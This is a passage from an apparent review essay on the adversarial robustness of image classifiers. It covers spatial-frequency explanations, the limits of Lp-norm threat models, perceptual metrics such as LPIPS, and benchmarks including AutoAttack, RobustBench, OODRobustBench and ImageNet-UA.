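To test the effect of low frequencies, Shao and colleagues trained additional networks with nearly the same procedure as the brain-guided ones. For one network, the altered images kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles intact. Its shift towards low frequencies was about twice as large as in the brain-guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. Another network, trained using a mixture of Gaussian masks, shifted up to four times as far. It was about as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital region,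 which had shifted only minimally.

The second result is less modest than it may sound, because the lateral occipital region is sixth in their list of seven and they report that robustness rises along the visual stream. A strong preference for low frequencies can apparently produce a worthwhile gain in robustness. But the brain-guided network was equally robust with hardly any such preference, so something else must account for most of its advantage.

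The evidence against the human band is also incomplete. Training that keeps only 28 to 56 cycles intact scrambles the lowest frequencies, and scrambling those alone reduced robustness more than scrambling the human band did. The harm may therefore come from losing low-frequency information rather than from using the human band. The combined experiment does not rule this out, because each altered image kept only one of the two bands intact. A better test would keep both intact in the same image.

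Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that training on altered images pushes a whole network towards one frequency band, whereas neurons in a single brain region prefer many different frequencies. Building such a mixture into the network's architecture might have a different effect. Their experiments cover only one architecture and 50 categories. These results are good evidence that a frequency preference learned from altered images cannot reproduce the benefit of brain guidance, but they do not show that frequency has no causal role.

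### What attack spectra measure

Li and colleagues and Shao and colleagues treat the spectrum of an attack as a measure of the frequencies a network relies on. But an attack of limited size concentrates on the frequencies where a small change has the largest effect, and these are not necessarily the ones that give the network most of its information.

In the earlier example of non-robust features, a linear classifier gave weights of 1 and 10 to measurements that averaged 1 and 0.1, so both contribute equally to a typical score. If the first is low-frequency and the second high-frequency, the best L2 attack puts about 99 per cent of its energy into the high-frequency measurement, because it changes each measurement in proportion to its weight. Someone who judged the classifier by the attack's spectrum would wrongly conclude that it almost ignores low frequencies.

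Another problem is that the same sensitivity to pixel changes determines both the attack's spectrum and the success that the spectrum is supposed to explain, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. Shao and colleagues obtained similar spectra with other attack sizes, an L2 limit and a one-step attack, which shows that the measurement is stable but does not remove this problem. Hybrid images and noise masking provide separate checks because they do not search for the pixel changes a network is most sensitive to, but Shao and colleagues used neither on their phase-scrambled networks.

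### Whether low-frequency training makes networks more human-like

To test the claim about human vision, Shao and colleagues compared how networks and one person's visual cortex responded to the same 1,000 photographs. For each pair of photographs, they measured how much the responses differed in a network's last internal layer and in three regions of the cortex, then correlated the two sets of differences. Most networks trained by phase scrambling matched the brain no better than ordinary ones. The strongest mixture of low-frequency masks improved the match slightly in two earlier regions, but far less than in the brain-guided networks, which had trained on this kind of brain data.

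Training modelled on human visual development can still produce more human-like behaviour when it changes more than frequency. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training sequence that imitates how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from infancy. The resulting networks relied more on shape and better withstood corruptions and attacks. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) combines similar changes in colour and sharpness with smoothly changing video, and also reports better robustness to corruptions. Both training sequences alter several image properties at once, so these results do not show that low frequencies are responsible for the improvements.

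In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, networks trained on blurred images first and sharp ones later did no better on the blurriest images than networks trained only on sharp ones. Networks that saw both kinds throughout training did much better, exceeding human accuracy by about 10 per cent. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* also found that training on a mixture let networks recognise objects over a broader range of frequencies. However, matching or exceeding human accuracy on blurred images does not mean that a network uses the same information as people.

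### A geometric explanation

Shao and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges its internal responses. The responses to all views of one object, from different angles or in different light, form a connected set called an object manifold. In the later stages of the visual stream, the manifolds of different objects become easier to separate with a flat boundary. A network that learns this arrangement will rely on features that stay stable across views of an object and differ between objects. Many of these features may be low-frequency. If so, the network's preference for low frequencies would be a by-product of the arrangement rather than the cause of robustness.

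Earlier work by the same group supports this idea. Brain-guided networks had more compact and more easily separated categories, and giving networks only the coarse geometry of human brain responses broadly reproduced the robustness benefit. The 2026 experiments weaken the frequency explanation, but they did not directly test the geometric one because they did not manipulate geometry.

Separated categories are also not sufficient. Let $m$ be the distance from an image's internal response to the nearest flat class boundary, and suppose that a pixel change of size $\varepsilon$ can move that response by at most $K\varepsilon$. The answer is safe whenever

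$$K\varepsilon<m.$$

Better separation between classes increases $m$, but a network with well-separated classes can still be easy to attack if $K$ is large. Frequency can affect both quantities, because a network may amplify some frequencies more than others and may place more of the difference between classes at some frequencies. The geometric and frequency explanations are therefore compatible. To distinguish between them experimentally, researchers would have to change the separation between classes while holding the network's sensitivity at each frequency fixed.

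## What an Lp bound measures and what it leaves out

Most results on frequency and robustness are stated as robust accuracy at some epsilon, so their meaning depends on what that figure measures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The score means that on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images, AutoAttack's four attacks failed to find a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value that made the network's answer differ from the original label.

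People often conclude more than an Lp bound supports. They assume that the Lp ball contains every harmless change, that every image in it keeps its label and looks unchanged, that the protection extends to other norms, and that real attackers stay inside the ball.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured how much two CIFAR-10 pictures changed when Logan Engstrom and others slightly rotated and shifted them. A person sees nearly the same dog and horse, but a network classified them as a cat and a truck. Each altered picture differed from its original in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 31 times the usual limit of 0.5, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87, more than 27 times the usual 8/255.

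Spatial frequency explains why such small movements produce such large distances. Take a row of $N$ pixels whose edges wrap around, and shift a wave with $u$ cycles by $s$ pixels. The size of the change, relative to the wave itself, is

$$\big|e^{-2\pi i us/N}-1\big|=2\,\big|\sin(\pi us/N)\big|.$$

Shifting a 32-pixel row by one pixel changes a wave with one cycle across the row by about 0.2 times the wave's L2 norm, and a wave with 16 cycles by 2 times its norm. The shift barely affects broad shading but swaps light and dark in the finest detail.

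Changes in brightness and colour can also easily move an image outside the ball. Adding 0.1 to every value produces a lighter picture of the same object, at an L2 distance of about 5.5 from the original. A larger epsilon would not solve the problem, because an L-infinity ball large enough to include the rotated dog would also include a plain grey square.

Adversarial training within an Lp ball gives little protection against small rotations and shifts. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models trained against L-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to both.

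### Images inside the ball that change their label

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that images close together in an Lp norm look alike. They recruited 399 people online and ran a separate study for each of three norms. In each study, one group labelled unaltered pictures, a second labelled adversarial examples made to stay similar to the originals, and a third labelled pictures with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well as the network. For MNIST digits, a member of the team drew the misleading changes by hand. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used gradient attacks that also raised SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images, for the second group and lowered it for the third.

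| Norm and dataset | Size of change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Adversarial, kept similar | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These results show that two changes of equal size can affect people very differently. The CIFAR-10 limits are twelve times the usual L2 limit and about three times the usual L-infinity limit, so the results are not evidence that the standard balls contain mislabelled images.

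If the correct label changes inside the ball, a robust model can be wrong because it keeps its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an input an invariance adversarial example. Writing $O(x)$ for the label that people give to $x$, the conditions are

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,$$

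and people must still see some valid class in $x^*$. To build these examples from MNIST digits, the researchers searched for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit permitted. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new digit.

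At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21 per cent of digits and the manual one on 26 per cent. At 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37 per cent and the manual one on 88 per cent. A limit of 0.4 lets an attacker darken white strokes to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, which removes most of the original digit's contrast and makes it easy to draw a different one.

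Tramèr and colleagues used these images to test a network that its designers had proved to be at least 87 per cent accurate under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its label matched the one people gave on 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the 50 images made by hand, its label matched people's on 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even where the change to the image has made that label wrong.

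Training for more robustness made this failure more common. On the examples of size 0.3 that people labelled differently from the original images, an undefended network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger limits agreed with people less often. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the failures, but models trained at large limits still did worse than the undefended one.

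A smaller epsilon cannot fully resolve the conflict. Suppose the nearest image with a different label from $x$ lies at distance $\varepsilon^*$, and another image, farther away, has the same label as $x$. A model robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may misclassify the farther image, and extending its robustness to cover that image forces it to misclassify the nearer one. Avoiding both errors would require a distance measure that places every image with the same label closer than any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

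Pixel norms are far from meeting that requirement. In Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a handwritten digit is closer in L0, L1 and L2 distance to some digits of other classes than to a noisy copy of itself. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

MNIST is an extreme case because its usual limits are so large. For CIFAR-10 at the standard 8/255, the best evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid, or 7.3 per cent of the test set. In 39 per cent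 of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, no object was clear enough to identify.

People would average 90.46 per cent accuracy on the attacked test set if they got right all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for how loss falls with network size, data and computation, and it predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. This limit is close to the 90.46 per cent estimate for people, which suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself.

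Three raters from the research team are too few to set a precise ceiling. They also misread more than one in ten of the same pictures before the attack, so the perturbations did not cause all of their mistakes. The test could also miss label changes, because the raters saw only pictures that had fooled the network. If an attack changed what people would see but not the network's answer, as in the MNIST experiments, the picture counted as a success for the network and nobody checked it. The 727 pictures are therefore good evidence that the standard ball contains some label changes, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

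### Visible changes and human contrast sensitivity

An image can keep its label and still look altered. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any Lp norm predicts when people notice a change. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels wide, and strengthened a perturbation step by step until the picture first looked different. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed attention checks.

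The central test works for all values of $p$ at once. If a perturbation changes $s$ pixel values by the same amount $a$, its norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two patterns with the same $s$ and $a$ therefore have equal norms for every $p$. If visibility depends on any of those norms, people should notice both patterns at the same strength. In the cat image, people noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median strength of 62 brightness levels, but they noticed changes at 37 levels when the 288 values surrounded the cat's eyes.

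The type of pattern mattered too. On the macaw, people noticed a PGD perturbation at a median L2 size of 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale, but they noticed a change that lowered the contrast by pushing every value equally towards mid-grey only at 4,402. Among the measures Sen and colleagues compared, the L3 norm came closest to people's judgements, though it did not fit them either. The participants watched each change build up from the original, which is not how people would normally see an attacked image.

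Published descriptions of how visible low-frequency attacks are differ but are compatible, because they refer to different perturbation limits. Sharma and colleagues found their attacks visible at 16/255 on ImageNet, while Maiya and colleagues called theirs imperceptible at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

Frequency matters because the eye is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. The contrast of a wave is its amplitude divided by the average brightness, and contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast a person can detect. In good light, sensitivity to steady patterns peaks at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree of visual angle and falls at lower and higher frequencies. A wave with $u$ cycles across a picture $W$ degrees wide has $u/W$ cycles per degree.

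On an ordinary desktop screen, a 299-pixel picture is about 8 centimetres wide, or 7.5 degrees at a distance of 60 centimetres. At that size, the eye is most sensitive to waves with about 15 to 38 cycles across the picture. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency mask kept waves of up to about 64 cycles, which includes that whole range. The finest waves the picture can hold, with 149 cycles, reach about 20 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is much lower. A perturbation labelled low-frequency can therefore be easier to see than fine grain of the same Lp size. Among low frequencies, only very gradual shading, well below one cycle per degree, is hard to see.

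On a mid-grey background, a wave with an amplitude of 16/255 has a contrast of about 12.5 per cent in stored pixel values, and one of 4/255 has about 3 per cent. Near the spatial frequencies they see best, people can detect contrasts of 1 per cent or less on a plain surface, so even the weaker wave might be visible in a clear sky. Texture of a similar frequency, such as fur or leaves, would hide it.

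Visibility also depends on display size. At its original size on the same screen, a CIFAR-10 picture spans less than one degree of visual angle, and its finest wave is at about 20 cycles per degree. Enlarging the picture tenfold lowers that to about 2 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. An Lp norm doesn't account for frequency, background or viewing distance, so no single epsilon can mark the limit of what people see.

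### Robustness under other norms

For a perturbation of $n$ values, the norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A guarantee in one norm therefore implies a guarantee in another, but often only for very small changes. Robustness to every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 ensures robustness to L2 changes only up to 8/255, or 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit. Any robustness to larger L2 changes depends on what the network happens to learn.

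Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how well training against one kind of attack protects a network against others. They trained each ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack and tested it against four: an L-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255, an L2 attack with a limit of 1, a spatial attack that bends the picture slightly, and a recolouring attack that alters its colours.

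| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

Training against either Lp norm gave considerable protection against recolouring and almost none against bending. L2 training also protected against L-infinity attacks better than L-infinity training protected against L2 attacks. The difference was larger on ImageNet-100, where the L-infinity network's accuracy was 55.7 per cent under L-infinity attacks and 3.7 per cent under L2. The L2 network's accuracy was 41.0 per cent under L2 attacks and 46.1 per cent under L-infinity. These comparisons depend on the limits chosen for each norm, but at the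 limits used on ImageNet-100, people noticed the different attacks about equally often.

Research from 2026 examines the shapes of the perturbations that different norms produce. An L1 limit restricts the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can spend it on a few large ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap $c$ on each individual change, so that the permitted set became

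$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

They ran three L1 attacks on networks with standard training, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. For each combination, they found the tightest L-infinity cap that preserved at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success. The cap never exceeded 32/255, and the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success under these caps. In 8 of the 18 combinations, the cap was no larger than the usual L-infinity limit for the dataset, so many L1 failures of undefended networks are also L-infinity failures.

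That overlap does not mean a defence built for one norm will work for the other. For adversarially trained networks, Shirian and colleagues found that the effect of a cap varied more. Some capped attacks did better than the uncapped originals. On a vision transformer, one attack's success rate rose from 63.5 to 67.25 per cent with a cap of 4/255. As with Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attacks, the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples that were open to it, so a high robust accuracy under L1 may partly reflect a weak search.

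Norms between L1 and L2 give intermediate shapes. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked convolutional networks and transformers with $p$ from 1 to 2. To compare equally effective attacks, they set epsilon separately for each norm, aiming to cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. They then measured how far each perturbation was concentrated in a few pixels and how little it changed under smoothing. Values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best balance of sparsity and smoothness. Choosing L1 or L2 by habit therefore also affects how sparse and smooth the tested perturbations are, and smoothness is closely related to spatial frequency.

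### What real attackers can do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask what an attacker would gain by staying inside a small Lp ball. In the usual test, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may make only a tiny change to it. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules, according to whether the attacker chooses the starting picture and what the result must look like.

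| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with no change a person could detect | the case that small Lp balls are meant to represent |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks or sounds genuine | a hidden command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
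| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | malware that must still work |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | a voice command when nobody is there to hear it |

Pirated streams of a boxing match show how far real attacks can be from the standard test. Broadcasters use software to find copies of their pay-per-view streams, and pirates try to evade it. Viewers are on the pirates' side and will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates do make such changes. Cropping moves the whole picture, so the result lies far outside any standard Lp ball.

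Other attacks are also not limited to an Lp ball. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness* lists fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, all of which can be plainly visible. An attacker who puts a sticker on an object cannot set each pixel of the camera's image separately and has no reason to keep the sticker faint.

Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches rather than full security analyses. They do not reject norms altogether, and they cite earlier work on spam filters that limited the number of changes an attacker could make and gave a realistic reason for that limit. They object that most papers on defences claim a security benefit without identifying an attacker who faces the assumed limit. This criticism does not apply to research that uses small perturbations to study what networks learn.

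### The case for Lp bounds

An Lp ball is defined exactly, so no human has to judge whether a perturbation falls within it. Goodfellow notes that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and Shirian and colleagues note that they make comparisons between attacks and models reproducible. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.6 per cent in 2021 to 73.7 per cent in 2024, and these figures can be compared because researchers kept the same limit of 8/255 and used similar attacks. A change of that size would be harder to see if each test relied on a new panel of people.

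The simple shape of an Lp ball makes proofs of robustness possible, such as the L2 guarantees of randomised smoothing. The set of all pictures that look the same to a person as the original has no known formula, so nobody can prove that a network classifies them all correctly.

Carlini and colleagues argued that a model's failure inside a small Lp ball is also informative. If no perturbation in the ball changes the image's true label, an attacker allowed to make any content-preserving change can also make these small ones. Given the same knowledge and control over the pixels, that attacker will succeed at least as often as one confined to the ball. The argument is weaker for physical attackers, who cannot control individual pixels.

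These advantages justify using the ball as a minimum requirement and a common standard for comparison, at a radius where people have checked that the correct label stays the same, but they are no reason to keep raising epsilon. Raising it on MNIST led to proofs of robustness to changes that turn one digit into another.

### Learned perceptual distances

One response is to replace the Lp norm with a distance closer to human judgement. An older candidate is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Sharif and colleagues used to guide their attacks. They found that it scores the horse and its slightly rotated copy at only 0.36 out of 1, but photographs of two different animals at 0.89.

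Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activity of an image classifier. The classifier processes both pictures, and the method rescales the activity in every layer and joins the results into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The perceptual threat model allows every picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. This set has an irregular shape, so the attacks can only approximate the best step and the projection. The stronger of the two attacks adds a penalty for leaving the set and maximises

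$$L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

adjusting $\lambda$ until it finds an adversarial example within the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS distance against human judgement by showing online participants pairs of pictures for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers correlated closely with average LPIPS distance computed from AlexNet's activations (r = 0.94). Even an untrained network gave a better match than L2 distance. Sen and colleagues had found that a deep network's representation did not fit people's judgements, but they compared individual patterns on three photographs, and a measure can rank whole classes of attack correctly while misjudging a particular picture.

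Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack to generate the training examples. Laidlaw and colleagues tried measuring distance with AlexNet and with the network being trained. The table gives the share of images on which a network withstood all the simpler attacks. For CIFAR-10, these were the four already described, and for ImageNet-100, they were the same four plus an attack on JPEG coefficients. In the row for training on all attacks, the CIFAR-10 result is the best of three ways of combining them. On ImageNet-100, the only practical way was to choose an attack at random at each step.

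| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, all simpler attacks | CIFAR-10, LPIPS attack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, all simpler attacks | ImageNet-100, LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| All simpler attacks | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
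| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The perceptually trained networks were not trained on any of the simpler attacks, so the gain on ImageNet-100 is substantial. On CIFAR-10, the version that used its own distance did barely better than training on all four attacks directly, but its training took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version did better but lost more than 12 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Both versions also gave less protection than a specialised defence. Under the L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, they scored 30.2 and 28.7 per cent, compared with 49.0 for L-infinity training. Perceptual training also improved relative mCE on common corruptions compared with ordinary adversarial training.

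The last column for each dataset shows that every network's accuracy fell below 10 per cent under the strongest attack within the LPIPS limit. Perceptual training therefore improved robustness to several known attacks, but it did not make the networks robust to the larger set of attacks it was designed for.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for L-infinity changes of at most 0.05 that would maximize the LPIPS distance. For almost every ImageNet-100 test picture, they found a nearly imperceptible change that pushed the distance above 0.5, the limit Laidlaw and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. A ball defined by LPIPS therefore leaves out some changes that people would barely notice, just as an Lp ball leaves out small rotations.

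Other perceptual metrics share LPIPS's weakness. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) began with 12,227 sets of three images, in which people had unanimously chosen one of two distorted images as closer to a reference. They then perturbed the chosen image until a metric scored the other one as closer. Changes that people would not notice could reverse the ranking of every metric they tested, old or new.

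Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a more robust version of LPIPS on adversarial examples and used it to bound new attacks on the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.3 per cent, depending on the network and the attack. Part of that drop may come from allowing larger changes, because they kept the limit at 0.5 even though the new metric gives much lower values than LPIPS for small pixel changes. They judged the changes invisible by looking at example images.

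Better metrics may narrow these gaps, but the proof by Tramèr and colleagues implies that a distance with no such errors could be used to build a perfect classifier. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers who use any similarity measure also show the altered images to people.

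## How image classifiers should be tested

A classifier can lead one robustness ranking and come close to last in another. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CARD-Deck, then the top entry on RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions. It was 96.5 per cent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 83.5 per cent on images from shifted distributions and 1.0 per cent under L-infinity attacks bounded at 8/255. An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 83.4, 64.6 and 49.4 per cent on the same tests. Neither model is better for every purpose, so testers need to know what a score covers before using it to support a claim.

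### Attacks inside an Lp ball

RobustBench takes its robust accuracy figures from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in this order:

1. PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes, which raises the usual training loss (cross-entropy)
2. the same attack with a loss based on ratios of differences between class scores
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer
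4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients

The ratio loss guards against a numerical failure. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the correct class's score leads by 10, $1-p$ is about 0.00005. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the model's answers unchanged but reduces $1-p$ to about $4\times10^{-44}$, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to handle reliably. PGD on that loss then stalls, and the model looks robust. The ratio loss avoids this because ratios of score differences stay the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive number.

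AutoAttack needs no tuning for each model, and it gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for almost every defence that Croce and colleagues tested. But a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, so RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude randomised smoothing, whose answers depend on random noise, and Nie and colleagues' CLIP defence, which takes gradient steps on suspicious images.

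AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should find few further errors unless the model's gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after evaluating a model whose designers had reported 52.4 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5 per cent, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts reduced it to 7.4 per cent.

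Leaderboard scores should be dated, because new models and attacks keep changing the ranking. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the top score was 66.6 per cent in March 2021, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7 per cent in 2024. The top model in *OODRobustBench*, from 2023, scored 70.7 per cent, but under a different attack.

### Robust accuracy under new conditions

Croce and colleagues also tested the RobustBench models on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 (a new sample of similar photographs) and CINIC-10 (pictures of the same classes from another source). Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on all three. On CIFAR-10-C, robust models generally did much better than the standard model, especially those trained for L2 robustness.

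This finding is evidence against any general claim that Lp robustness is useless elsewhere, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Models in this collection with higher robust accuracy often have higher ordinary accuracy too, which could explain the correlation by itself. The CIFAR-10-C score is also an average over 15 corruptions, so it can rise because of gains on noise and blur even when accuracy on fog falls.

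Croce and colleagues found other weaknesses that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Most models trained for L-infinity robustness were underconfident: their accuracy was higher than their confidence. The average gap between the two was 21 per cent for these models and 4 per cent for the standard one, although a simple rescaling removed much of the difference. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes, and L-infinity attacks were especially damaging on pictures of deer.

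Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether models can withstand attacks on images that have already changed, such as photographs taken in fog. They evaluated each of 706 models on 79 altered test sets, which covered 15 corruptions at five severities and four collections of pictures from other sources. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and gave similar results. They also attacked the original test images with six methods the models had not been trained against, including a larger perturbation limit, a different norm, colour changes and bending.

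The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for models trained against L-infinity attacks. The final rank uses the average of the scores for shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy under unfamiliar attacks | Rank on original images | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (2023) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
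| AS (2023) | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT (2022) | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE (2020) | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |

On average, these CIFAR-10 models lost 18 points of robust accuracy on shifted images, but 30 points in fog and 32 under altered contrast. Lower ordinary accuracy explains only part of the loss. Before any attack, the BDM model classified 93.2 per cent of the original images correctly, and about 76 per cent of those classifications stayed correct under attack. On shifted images, it classified 76.0 per cent correctly before any attack, and only about 58 per cent of those classifications stayed correct. Gaussian noise lowered HAT's robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of 9 points across the models.

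Robust accuracy on the original images nevertheless predicted robust accuracy on most kinds of shifted image, with a straight line explaining more than 90 per cent of the variation between models. The fit was poorer for noise, fog and contrast. How much of a gain in robustness carries over depends on the slope of the line, not on how closely it fits. For ImageNet models in fog, the slope was about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on the original images came with a gain of about 1 point in fog.

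Li, Wang and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on original images. They predict that it would reach only 66 per cent on shifted images for CIFAR-10 and 43 per cent for ImageNet, both at the usual L-infinity limits. The extrapolation extends almost 30 points beyond the best CIFAR-10 model, so the exact figures are uncertain. The small slope for fog, however, was measured, and it supports Gilmer and Hendrycks's complaint that progress inside the ball carries over poorly to fog.

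### Attacks that a model has not trained against

Robust accuracy in an Lp ball does not reliably predict robustness to other kinds of attack. In *OODRobustBench*, L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 predicted robustness to recolouring well, but it was almost unrelated to robustness against attacks that bend the image or against the stronger LPIPS-bounded attack.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark for this problem called ImageNet-UA. They later expanded the paper and retitled it *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The benchmark's main rule is that nobody may train a model on the attacks used to test it. The current version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each is a function $A$ that turns an image $x$ and some adjustable settings $\delta$ into an altered image. The attacker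 uses PGD to search the set

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta):\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The Lp limit here applies to each attack's settings, not directly to the pixels. In the Snow attack, for example, $\delta$ controls the intensity of individual snowflakes. The main test uses eight core attacks: Snow, JPEG, Gabor, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. The summary score, UA2, is the average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues had people check that the pictures kept their content at this strength.

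| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large transformer | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |
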